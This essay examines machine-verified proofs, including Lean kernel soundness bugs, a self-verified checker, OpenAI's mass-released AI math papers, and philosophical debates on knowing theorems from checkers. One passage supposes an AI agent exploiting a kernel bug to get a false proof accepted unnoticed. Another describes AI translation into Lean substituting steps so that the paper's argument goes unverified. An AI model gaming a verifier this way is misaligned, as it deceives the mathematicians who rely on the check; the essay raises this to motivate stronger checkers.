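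*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to the kernel's treatment of definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as "a tree is a list of trees". The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. The conversion dropped any parameter that the rest of the definition didn't use, so the kernel never checked that parameter. Someone could put nonsense there and use it to derive False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition directly to the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, the strictest check the manual recommended.

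Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file got past both checkers. Nanoda's bug had been made public and fixed about a week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of learning of their own bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticizes Lean for storing complete proofs so that other checkers can recheck them. He argues that this design pushes too much machinery into the kernel, where the bug then appeared. He also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent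 checker nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, because it shows that independent checkers can catch kernel errors. But the AI system found these errors by searching the kernel for faults, and nanoda did not discover them while checking somebody's proof.

An AI agent that got stuck on one of the 819,000 theorems in the Riemann proof could have exploited a bug like these, and no human reader would have noticed. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to. He still thinks the concern justifies checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability.

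### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner started with a checker that would justify each step it took with a proof in set theory. He described the idea to Claude on 30 July and worked on it for a few weeks, but the checker was too slow for practical use. Its successor, con-leche, replaces these separate proofs with a single proof that covers the whole program. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026), Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

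The proof that con-leche is sound interprets Lean's types as sets. Every statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members. Everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in this way, so it can never accept a proof of False. This also covers possible flaws in Lean's logic, because a contradiction would have no such interpretation. Con-leche is also fast, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

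The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already make this assumption whenever they prove anything. It is more awkward that Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, because someone who distrusts the kernel may distrust that proof too. But a kernel bug would undermine the proof only if the proof happened to exploit it.

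The software that turns con-leche into a running program is another weak point. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug was in a low-level function for cutting pieces out of text, which misbehaved when given an astronomically large position, and not in the kernel. It affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the version used to build the Riemann archive. This is a good reason to use kernels that don't depend on Lean's own compiler. Nanoda and con-ron are both written in Rust. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche and comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm.

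All of these kernels accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers. They checked the inert export file, so hostile code in the archive could not interfere. Lean's official kernel and nanoda predate con-leche and did not come from Anthropic, and dozens of other people repeated the build. This independence matters because Claude helped to write the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran Sutherland's checks, which he carried out with Anthropic's coding agent. If the proof is invalid, all of these programs wrongly accepted it. That is possible, but far less likely than an error in an ordinary published proof that two or three referees have read.

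### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most machine proofs have not had this level of scrutiny. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, announcing it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, roughly one for each problem. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed full or partial success on about 9% of them. Torres cites 377 results, from a Quanta Magazine report written six weeks later. This is probably the same count of problems after changes to the collection, which OpenAI has continued to update.

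Buzzard says that about 45% of papers have some Lean code, while Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% have a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code. Since 290 is 40% of the 722 papers, close to the other two figures, but 78% of 372, all three figures must refer to papers. The small differences presumably reflect different dates and different ideas of what counts as complete.

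In about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published whatever was ready. Without these cases, only about 35% of the papers have Lean code that at least states the main result. Buzzard expects that the code would mostly pass his tests, but nobody had run them systematically when he wrote.

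OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. We should expect this if the checks work, since a wrong sign is the kind of faulty step that a kernel rejects. But three cases are weak evidence, and errors are also found more often in papers that people read. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow 2026) quotes an earlier warning from OpenAI that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

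### Validity, fidelity and significance

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three things people may mean when they say a result has been verified. Derivational validity means that every step follows, which a kernel can check. Representational fidelity means that the formal statement, with all its definitions, expresses the question mathematicians were asking. Epistemic significance means that the result is new and worth having. The theorems joined by "and" in the proof-listing program are valid but have no significance.

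Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine could never settle fidelity, even in principle. To prove that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q, a program would need a formal version of Q, say S′, and whether S′ expresses Q is the original problem again. So at some point somebody has to judge, without proof, that a formal statement expresses the question. The regress convinces me that a proof can't settle fidelity, but I'm less convinced that the judgement has to come from a person.

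No formal proof can establish that a Lean statement faithfully expresses the mathematical prose it formalises. That is a matter of judgement for an expert, though an AI model that reads both prose and Lean could make the same judgement.

Their measurements show how much work such a judgement can take. They studied an earlier and smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026. A person has to read only the statements, which came to 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's, and a reader has to compare each of these with the standard meaning. According to the project's records, AI agents did the review.

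One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Critics objected that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires, and four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a case where reading the statement is not enough. That is hard to accept, because by their own account the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups have it. The remaining doubt can only concern the statement's other definitions, 22 in all, and a specialist who also knows Lean could settle it by reading 223 lines.

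Kallel and El Louadi are more convincing when they point out that automatic checking removes a benefit of refereeing. A referee who works through a proof line by line also learns whether the statement makes sense, but when a kernel does the checking, nobody learns this unless someone deliberately checks.

A Lean proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, as *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows. An AI system translating a paper into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. The theorem is still proved, but the paper's argument is unverified. Asher found a milder version of this in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's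 Last Theorem, where some intermediate results are narrower than those in the source papers, though he found no errors. Alpöge has not yet written a paper to accompany his archive. When he does, the Lean check will not show that the paper's explanation is correct, so mathematicians will have to read it.

Verification therefore removes the need for anyone to understand the proof, but somebody still has to understand the statement. Otherwise a kernel could accept a proof and nobody could say what had been proved. The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case, because thousands of people understand the statement and Mathlib expresses it in a few lines. Those people can now be very confident that it is true without being able to follow the proof. Whether they know it, and whether they know it a priori (without relying on observation), depends on what justification a machine check gives someone who can't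 check the proof by reading it.

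## Whether someone can know a theorem on the machine's word

On the afternoon of 21 November 2026, a number theorist could read the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, recognise the Riemann hypothesis in it, and come to believe it without having followed any of the proof. Whether such a person knows the hypothesis is true is a version of a problem philosophers took up in the late 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

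### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions with a common border match. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and another mathematician published a second in 1880. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, both had failed by 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw in Kempe's.

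Kempe's plan was sound, and Appel and Haken kept it. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest regions, and four colours are enough for any smaller map. If this smallest map had a region with only three neighbours, we could merge that region into one of them, colour the resulting map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one free, so the map wouldn't need five colours after all. Mathematicians call such a region "reducible" because no smallest counterexample can contain it. The theorem follows if there is a list of reducible pieces such that every map must contain at least one of them. Kempe's list consisted of regions with two, three, four and five neighbours, but his argument that regions with five neighbours are reducible was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that entry with larger clusters of regions, called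 configurations.

Appel and Haken at first needed 1,834 configurations to prove the four color theorem, and later cut the list to 1,482. Checking them took more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, remark in a footnote that people may have the patience for 1,482, since the phone game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But a single configuration can involve millions of cases. Four other mathematicians later found a proof that needs only 633 configurations, and Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), counts 137 of these that are of the largest size, with about 20 million cases each. Someone who checked one case a second without stopping would need about 87 years for those 137.

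Many mathematicians were "rather dismayed", as Appel and Haken put it. Haken's son gave one of the first talks on the proof, at Berkeley in 1977, and Appel said that the audience split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct (retold in Secco and Pereira 2017, *Proofs Versus Experiments*). The younger people had a point, since the best-known error in the proof was in the part that people had checked by hand. A student, Ulrich Schmidt, found it in the early 1980s, and Appel and Haken corrected it.

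Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research, was still unhappy with a proof that combined a text people could check with computer code they could not. He points out that running the same program again is weak evidence because it repeats any mistake the programmer made. In 2000 he set out to verify part of the code for the shorter proof, and by 2005 he had a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. After that, people had to trust only Coq's general-purpose kernel, rather than a program written specially for colouring maps.

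The formal proof didn't make the theorem easy to understand. Robin Thomas, one of the four who found the shorter proof, had written in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that nobody yet fully understood the result. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* described new insights into graphs (networks of points and lines) that mathematicians had gained by returning to the problem. Nobody seems to regard this work as an attempt to find out whether four colours are enough.

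### Tymoczko and the Martian genius

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that the 1976 proof had changed what mathematics is. His 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A proof convinces mathematicians, they could in principle write it out formally, and it is surveyable, which means that a person can go through it and check it.
2. The four-colour proof convinces mathematicians, and they could presumably formalise it, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could live long enough to check the computer's part.
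3. Mathematicians fill this gap by running a computer, and they trust the result because they have evidence that such programs and machines are reliable.
4. Evidence about the reliability of machines comes from experience.

If this is right, mathematicians must either deny that the theorem has a proof or accept that proofs can include something like an experiment. Tymoczko took the second option. He thought that people did know the four-colour theorem, and that it was the first theorem they knew a posteriori, meaning from experience. Stuart Shanker took the first option in 1987, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that proofs and experiments are different kinds of thing, and that Appel and Haken had therefore solved the four-colour problem empirically and there was no four-colour theorem.

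Tymoczko illustrated his view with a story set on Mars. A genius named Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. At first he does this only for routine lemmas, but later for whole theorems. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of the missing proofs, but Simon's prestige is so great that they accept the rest too, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that this would be an appeal to authority and no longer mathematics. He then observed that "by computer" works in the same way. People accept "by computer" and reject "Simon says" only because they have strong evidence that computers are reliable, so that evidence must be part of how they know the theorem.

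The story is a little unfair to Simon, since every proof the other Martians reconstruct is evidence that he, too, is reliable. It is also a poor analogy for the Riemann case. Simon asks people to believe him and shows them nothing, whereas Alpöge published every step and left out only the version for human readers. Anyone who doubts the result can download the archive and run a checker of their choice. Simon is more like an AI model that announces a theorem and gives either no proof or a prose proof that nobody has checked.

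### Did the computer change anything?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's long argument doesn't become a proof in some new sense of the word because I can't follow it, and neither does one that no mathematician can follow. On this view, surveyability matters because it helps people tell whether they have a proof. Teller's reply works well against the claim that the 17 million lines are not a proof, but it doesn't explain how someone who can't read them knows they are correct.

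Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the evidence was partly empirical but denied that this was new. Frank Nelson Cole's factorisation of 2^67 − 1 illustrates their point. Multiplying his two factors by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and many additions. Someone who believes the answer has to believe that they made no slip and read the final figure correctly, and both beliefs are about what happened on a sheet of paper. If such beliefs make a result empirical, much of arithmetic was empirical centuries before computers.

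This is a good objection to the claim that 1976 was a turning point, but anyone who makes it has to accept the part of Tymoczko's conclusion that worried people most, and extend it to long calculations in general. Dag Prawitz, as Secco and Pereira describe his view, agrees that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori. He makes this easier to accept by adding that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

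Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, denies that mathematics has become empirical. He points out that large calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and nobody accepted them as a proof. In 2004 Xavier Gourdon computed the first ten trillion zeros and found them all where the hypothesis places them, but the next one could still have been somewhere else. A proof covers all the zeros. Tymoczko could still agree with this, because in his view the empirical part is the belief that the proof is correct.

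### Burge on memory and machines

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer can give someone a priori knowledge. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* explains his view through the example of memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof wonders whether she has already proved a certain lemma, remembers that she did so yesterday, and carries on. Although it is an empirical fact that she proved it, she relies on the reasoning she remembers, and her memory only keeps that reasoning available to her. She doesn't argue "I have a memory of proving this lemma, my memory is usually right, so the lemma is probably true." If she did, mathematical papers would have to include evidence about their authors' memories.

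Burge calls memory a rational resource, something people rely on to reason at all. People may trust such a resource without first testing it, unless they find a reason to doubt it. A thermometer isn't a rational resource, because it supplies information that reasoning alone can't. Burge puts Appel and Haken's computer in the same category as memory, because it carried out steps they could have done themselves. In his view, they inferred the theorem from the computer's reasoning, without using their evidence that the machine worked properly as a premise.

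Burge had earlier defended a similar view of testimony, that is, of believing something because someone else says so. According to *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, the milder idea that people may trust what others tell them without first collecting evidence of their honesty goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Burge went further and held that some beliefs people acquire in this way are a priori.

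The difference between Burge and Tymoczko is easiest to see with con-leche, the checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Someone might reason that whatever con-leche accepts is true, that con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the hypothesis is therefore true. The first premise is a theorem, if set theory is consistent. The second is about what happened on some computers in November 2026, and nobody can prove it. Tymoczko would say this makes the conclusion empirical. Burge would say a person who trusts the checker doesn't need the second premise, just as the mathematician doesn't need a premise about her memory.

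This probably doesn't describe everyone's thinking. A reader who has just learned from a web page that con-leche accepted the file probably reasons from the second premise. Burge's account is a much better fit for people who use a checker in their own work, such as someone who writes a Lean proof line by line and lets the kernel confirm each step.

### An opaque model and a transparent checker

Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at every stage. Duede and Davey call the program "mathematically transparent" and think Burge's argument works only for such machines. Nobody can explain the computation inside a large neural network in the same way, so a network isn't carrying out the user's reasoning, however often it is right.

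Duede and Davey ask readers to imagine a network trained to sort graphs by whether they can be coloured with four colours. It makes no mistakes on the test examples, and then classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colourable. (The real program had to show that the configurations were reducible, which is harder, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) They think this would be strong evidence for the theorem, of the kind that a good track record gives, but not mathematical knowledge. They say the same of an example from Burge that resembles Simon, a genius whose explanations nobody can follow.

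They propose having the opaque system write a formal proof and give it to a transparent checker. The person then relies on the checker, which does what a human checker would do, only faster. At any moment somebody could say which inference the program was testing and which rule it was applying. So people can have a priori knowledge of a theorem even if the process that produced the proof is unintelligible and nobody can read the proof.

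This fits the Riemann case well, but there are three difficulties. The first is that the checker has to be transparent to somebody, and most number theorists have never read a kernel. So Duede and Davey's argument applies directly, at best, to the few people who know how a kernel works, and everyone else relies on what they say.

A real kernel also does things that no human referee does. For example, the flaw behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in code for simplifying self-referring definitions, and nobody reading a paper does anything similar. Checkers that stay closer to human reasoning, such as the first one Breitner built, tend to be slower. So transparency is a matter of degree, and the fast kernels that can check 17 million lines are less transparent than the simple checker Duede and Davey imagine.

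The third difficulty is that people may trust a resource by default only while they have no reason to doubt it. By November 2026 they had a reason, because two kernels had accepted a proof of something false a few months before. The communities responded with repeated builds and independent kernels, and much of the resulting evidence is about machines, as Tymoczko would have predicted. Duede and Davey could reply that this evidence only removes a doubt. If a mathematician fears that she was feverish when she proved a lemma, and then learns from her diary that she was well, her knowledge of the lemma still doesn't rest on the diary. The reply is reasonable, but it means that whether people know the Riemann hypothesis a priori, though not whether they know it at all, depends on a subtle distinction between evidence that supports a belief and evidence that removes a doubt.

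### The rule-following objection

Tanswell and Berg think language models can never supply proper mathematical justification, and that neither human nor computer checking fully fixes this. They start from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's later work. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers. Kripke imagined an operation called "quus" that gives the same answers as "plus" for numbers up to some size nobody has reached, and always gives 5 after that. Every sum a person has calculated fits both, so past answers can't show which one they were following.

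Tanswell and Berg apply this to models, which learn from a finite amount of text. A model may have picked up a concept that matches ours in every case anyone has tested but differs in the next one. It might, for example, treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof. They compare trusting such a model to using the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random trials to check whether a number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes each trial with a probability of at most one in four, so its chance of passing fifty trials is less than one in 10^30. Mathematicians still don't count passing the test as a proof that the number is prime.

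People might go wrong in the same way. Tanswell and Berg answer that humans share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge like this, whereas models already behave strangely. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the argument doesn't depend on models remaining unreliable. Their examples of strange behaviour come mostly from GPT-4 and earlier models. If later models stop behaving strangely, the only remaining difference will be that they aren't human, and it isn't obvious why that alone should matter.

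They also doubt that human checking can help. Models write fluently and make mistakes in places where no competent mathematician would, so a referee must stay alert on every line, which gets harder as the mistakes become rarer. Using Cory Doctorow's term, they call such a referee a "reverse centaur", a human who supports a machine that does the thinking. This is a serious practical worry about the papers OpenAI released in October 2026, more than half of which have no complete Lean certificate.

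Their case against computer checking is weaker because it depends on a step that the Riemann proof didn't involve. They consider a system in which one model writes a proof in prose and a model then translates it into Lean. The translation can be wrong, so Lean may accept a proof of some other, trivial statement. Torres points out that the Riemann proof had no written version for the Lean code to differ from. The communities had also matched the formal statement to Mathlib's.

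The kernel also prevents a deviant concept from doing damage inside a formal proof. Suppose a model has somehow picked up quus and uses it in Lean:

```
def quus (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a + b < 1000000 then a + b else 5

theorem quus_eq_add (a b : Nat)
    (h : a + b < 1000000) : quus a b = a + b := by
  simp [quus, h]
```

The first part defines quus, which gives the ordinary sum if that sum is below a million and 5 otherwise. The theorem states that quus agrees with addition under the assumption h that the sum is below a million. The last line proves it by unfolding the definition and using h. If the model leaves out h, the theorem is false, because quus gives 5 for 999,999 and 1, and the kernel will reject any attempt to prove it. Calling the operation "addition" would not change this, since the kernel uses the definition and not what anyone meant by the name. The same definition applies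 on line 1,389 as on every other line.

Kripke's puzzle applies to the kernel too, because a physical computer has also run only finitely many checks. But it applies equally to people, and Tanswell and Berg say they aren't defending general scepticism. They accept that the workings of proof checkers, unlike those of models, are open to inspection.

They also argue that people can subvert machines. Someone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't have to worry about a cyberattack, and Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that the danger is real. This danger is a good reason to think that following a proof gives a person something that a certificate doesn't. But someone who has only heard from a teacher that Euclid was right also lacks what following the proof provides, and still knows that there are infinitely many primes.

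### Trusting mathematicians and trusting checkers

Mathematicians trust each other's results, and few check every theorem they cite. Andrew Granville notes in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that they prove new results by reducing them to ones that other mathematicians have already accepted, without going back to the axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. Wiles's proof appeared in 1995, and for the next 31 years most people who believed the theorem, including most mathematicians, relied on the word of the experts who had read the proof. In 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude took 11 days to write a formal proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. It would be very odd to say that only the experts who had read Wiles's proof knew the theorem before then.

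The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that if I have good reasons to think that you have good reasons to believe something, then I have good reasons to believe it too, even if I don't know your reasons and couldn't follow them. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. He concluded that either people can know things without possessing the evidence, or only the community knows in such cases.

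In a second paper, published in 1991, he argued that a person relying on an expert has to assume the expert is honest, competent, careful and a good judge of the limits of their own knowledge. Most of these are facts about character, which outsiders find hard to check.

Boredom, dishonesty and concern for reputation can affect a human checker but not a kernel. People who rely on a kernel need only assume that it works, which they can test by running another. They don't need to trust the person who wrote the proof. Alpöge's joke about the page count gave readers some reason to doubt his other statements, but no new reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. A joke like that in the middle of a prose proof would have been much more damaging.

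People still have to trust those who ran the checks and reported the results. Sutherland used an AI agent to run his, so if the agent's report had been the only evidence, readers would have been relying on an opaque model. His log gives details that others can compare. The build finished at 16:43 UTC on 20 November, Lean's kernel had rechecked all 175,187 files by about 18:17 with no rejections, and nanoda accepted the proof at 19:05. At 22:05 the comparator tool was still running. Anyone who believed the hypothesis at the announcement was trusting Alpöge, but by the next afternoon there were far better grounds for believing it and much less need to trust him.

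The Riemann case differs from ordinary testimony because nobody has followed the proof. When a pupil learns from a teacher that π is irrational, somebody further back has followed a proof. If testimony can only pass on knowledge that somebody already has, it may seem that nobody knows the hypothesis is true.

But Hardwig's principle requires only that somebody has good reasons, and understanding the proof is just one kind of good reason. Sutherland understands the statement, knows what it means for a kernel to accept a proof, and saw several kernels accept this one. Those are good reasons to believe the hypothesis, though they don't explain why it is true. People with good grounds for trusting him can rely on them too. Anyone who denies that he knows the hypothesis has to say what he lacks. The answer can't be a lower risk of error, because human readers of a proof this long would make far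 more mistakes than the kernels.

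## Results that nobody has read

Because Andrew Sutherland already understood the Riemann hypothesis, he could learn from a kernel that it is true. If nobody has read a theorem's statement, nobody learns anything when a kernel accepts its proof. A company could now easily set an AI system to work on thousands of problems and log every theorem whose proof a kernel accepts in a file that no employee ever opens. Even the October release, which OpenAI published deliberately, contains far more papers than anyone is likely to have read.

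Nobody has any belief about a theorem in an unopened log file, so nobody knows it in the ordinary sense. But some philosophers have defended kinds of knowledge that don't depend on what any one person believes.

### Popper's unread tables

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, distinguished three worlds: physical things, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is reporting a state of mind. Examiners who certify that a thesis is an original contribution to knowledge are talking about the third world, and Popper thought that scientific knowledge always belongs there.

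Karl Popper imagines a computer that prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the entries. The entry for 2, which begins 0.30102999566398, is a small theorem about which power of 10 equals 2. Popper argues that each entry contains objective knowledge whether or not anybody reads it. He requires only that somebody, even a visitor from space, could in principle decipher the book. He compares the unread book to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left.

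Popper's main argument compares two disasters in which people lose their machines and everything they have learned. In the first, the libraries survive, along with people's ability to learn from them, and civilisation eventually recovers. In the second, the libraries burn too, and recovery takes many millennia. He thinks the difference shows how real the third world is, and how independent it is of anybody's mind.

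Borges's Library of Babel makes this less convincing. If the survivors of a third disaster had only the complete Library, they could never find the useful books, so they would be no better off than people without libraries. Real libraries help because people chose which books to write and keep.

Popper could reply that this concerns only how useful the library is, since he allows that objective knowledge may be useless or even false. But nobody can know a falsehood in the ordinary sense, so his "objective knowledge" means something closer to "content that somebody could examine". He would not have minded this objection, and says that whether he is entitled to the word "knowledge" is of no interest. His tables do have one advantage over Borges's shelves, though he doesn't use it in his argument. They were printed by a computer that calculates correctly, so anyone who opens one has a good reason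 to trust it. A kernel gives the same kind of reason for trusting an entry in a log file.

### Public but undiscovered

Knowledge can also go unnoticed even when people have read every piece of it. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who worked within Popper's framework, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson (1986), *Fish oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, gives his best-known example. One group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and its platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold, tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets. The two groups hardly ever cited each other, which Spasser (1997), in *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge*, calls "bibliographically noninteractive". Swanson combined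 their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Three years later a small trial found that it helped patients with the more common form of the syndrome.

Swanson's conclusion was a reasonable guess that doctors still had to test, but in mathematics anything that follows from two theorems is itself a theorem. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the known formula by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. Since 20 November 2026 the hypothesis has been a theorem, so this bound holds unconditionally. For x = 10^40 the error is less than 3.7 × 10^20, while the number of primes is about 1.1 × 10^38, so the formula is correct to about 17 digits. Quite possibly nobody had worked out this particular consequence, though anyone who knew both theorems could have done so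 in a minute.

It would be pedantic to deny that a number theorist who knew both theorems knew this. The case is harder when different people know the two halves. In LSE's *Who Knows?*, a physicist confirms an interpretation of string theory, and a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if that interpretation is correct. They never discuss their results, but an assistant adds both to a draft written in advance and publishes it. The example is meant to show that the team can know that parallel universes exist although neither researcher does.

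### Papers that everyone has forgotten

The example is modelled on the work of the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks scientific knowledge can be a state of a social entity (*When is There a Group that Knows?*). Povich sets out Bird's conditions in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*. A community knows something if it is true, if the members who need it could get at it, and if the community does three things. It must produce statements, such as journal articles, have procedures, such as peer review, that make those statements more likely to be true, and use the statements in deciding what to do or think next.

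Bird illustrates this with two scientists. Dr Q., a recluse, dies without sharing her results, so she knew them but the scientific community never did. Dr N. publishes her result in a reputable journal, and after her death everybody forgets it. Bird says the community still knows her result because any scientist could look it up. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, had already suggested that a century-old discovery may be part of what is known about the world even if nobody alive has examined the records.

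Much depends on what "could look it up" means. Bawden, in *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*, mentions important information found only in an outdated printed reference book that had survived largely by chance. Bird's account seems to imply that a community can lose knowledge when a library discards a book.

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks the community doesn't know Dr N.'s result. She argues that people who know something can reasonably act on it, and that a community acts only through its members. If regulators who had never heard of Dr N. approved a drug that was safe only because of her result, they would be lucky. Lackey also imagines that most scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N. found and teach it to their students. Bird would then have to say that the community knows one thing while asserting the contrary.

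Povich replies that the regulators' decision agreed with the result but was not based on it. He contrasts them with a community that could act on the result, where one automated system finds Dr N.'s paper and checks its statistics, and a second uses the result to recommend a drug, which an official approves with a click. The paper then helps to cause the decision, though no human knows what it says. He also suggests that the availability of her paper undermines the belief of the scientists who think the opposite, even if they haven't read it.

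*Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) discusses a similar case from Lackey. The 47 members of a UN population commission enter data into a computer, which calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the New York Times. No member is aware of it. Lackey compares the announcement to an automatic door opening. If the members had to vote on funding for Latinos, she says, the computer's result would not influence them. Hiller and Randall answer that a vote is the wrong test, because this commission doesn't use its knowledge by consulting its members' memories. It could agree beforehand that the computer's result will decide how it votes. They conclude that whether a group knows a result depends on whether its people and devices together serve its purposes, and that the result's accessibility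 is neither necessary nor sufficient.

A case much like Dr N.'s happened in mathematics. In 1894 the English mathematician L. J. Rogers published two identities, with proofs, and hardly anyone noticed. One of them implies that any whole number can be split into a sum in equally many ways under two different rules. Under the first rule, the numbers in the sum must differ from each other by at least 2, and under the second, they must all end in 1, 4, 6 or 9, with repeats allowed. For the number 6, the first rule allows 6, 5 + 1 and 4 + 2, and the second allows 6, 4 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

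Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught mathematician from southern India, found the same identities before 1913 but could not prove them. G. H. Hardy, his collaborator in Cambridge, showed them to other mathematicians, who couldn't prove them either, and in 1916 Percy MacMahon printed them in a textbook as unproved. The next year Ramanujan came across Rogers's paper while leafing through old volumes of the Proceedings of the London Mathematical Society.

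Rogers was still alive, so at least one person had known the identities all along. But Bird's account implies that the mathematical community had known them too, even while Hardy was asking around for a proof. A defender could say that a community, like a person, sometimes can't recall what it knows. Lackey's description seems more natural. She would say that the community was only in a position to know, like someone whose friend has confessed to a crime in a letter still unopened on the desk.

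Povich thinks that the comparison with the letter begs the question and that Dr N.'s paper is more like a memory nobody is currently recalling. The memory comparison is plausible for Dr N. and for Rogers, because somebody once had the thought and recorded it. It is much less plausible for a theorem in a log file, which nobody has ever thought about. Such a theorem is more like the unopened letter, except that it has no human author who knows what it says.

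In *When do groups know*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey argues that a group's belief can be justified only if at least some of its members, perhaps a significant share of those with authority to decide, justifiably believe the same thing. She does not require any of them to understand it deeply.

### A proof in a hundred heads

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. Many people know parts of its original proof, but nobody knows all of it. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) argue in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that only a social account can explain how the theorem is known.

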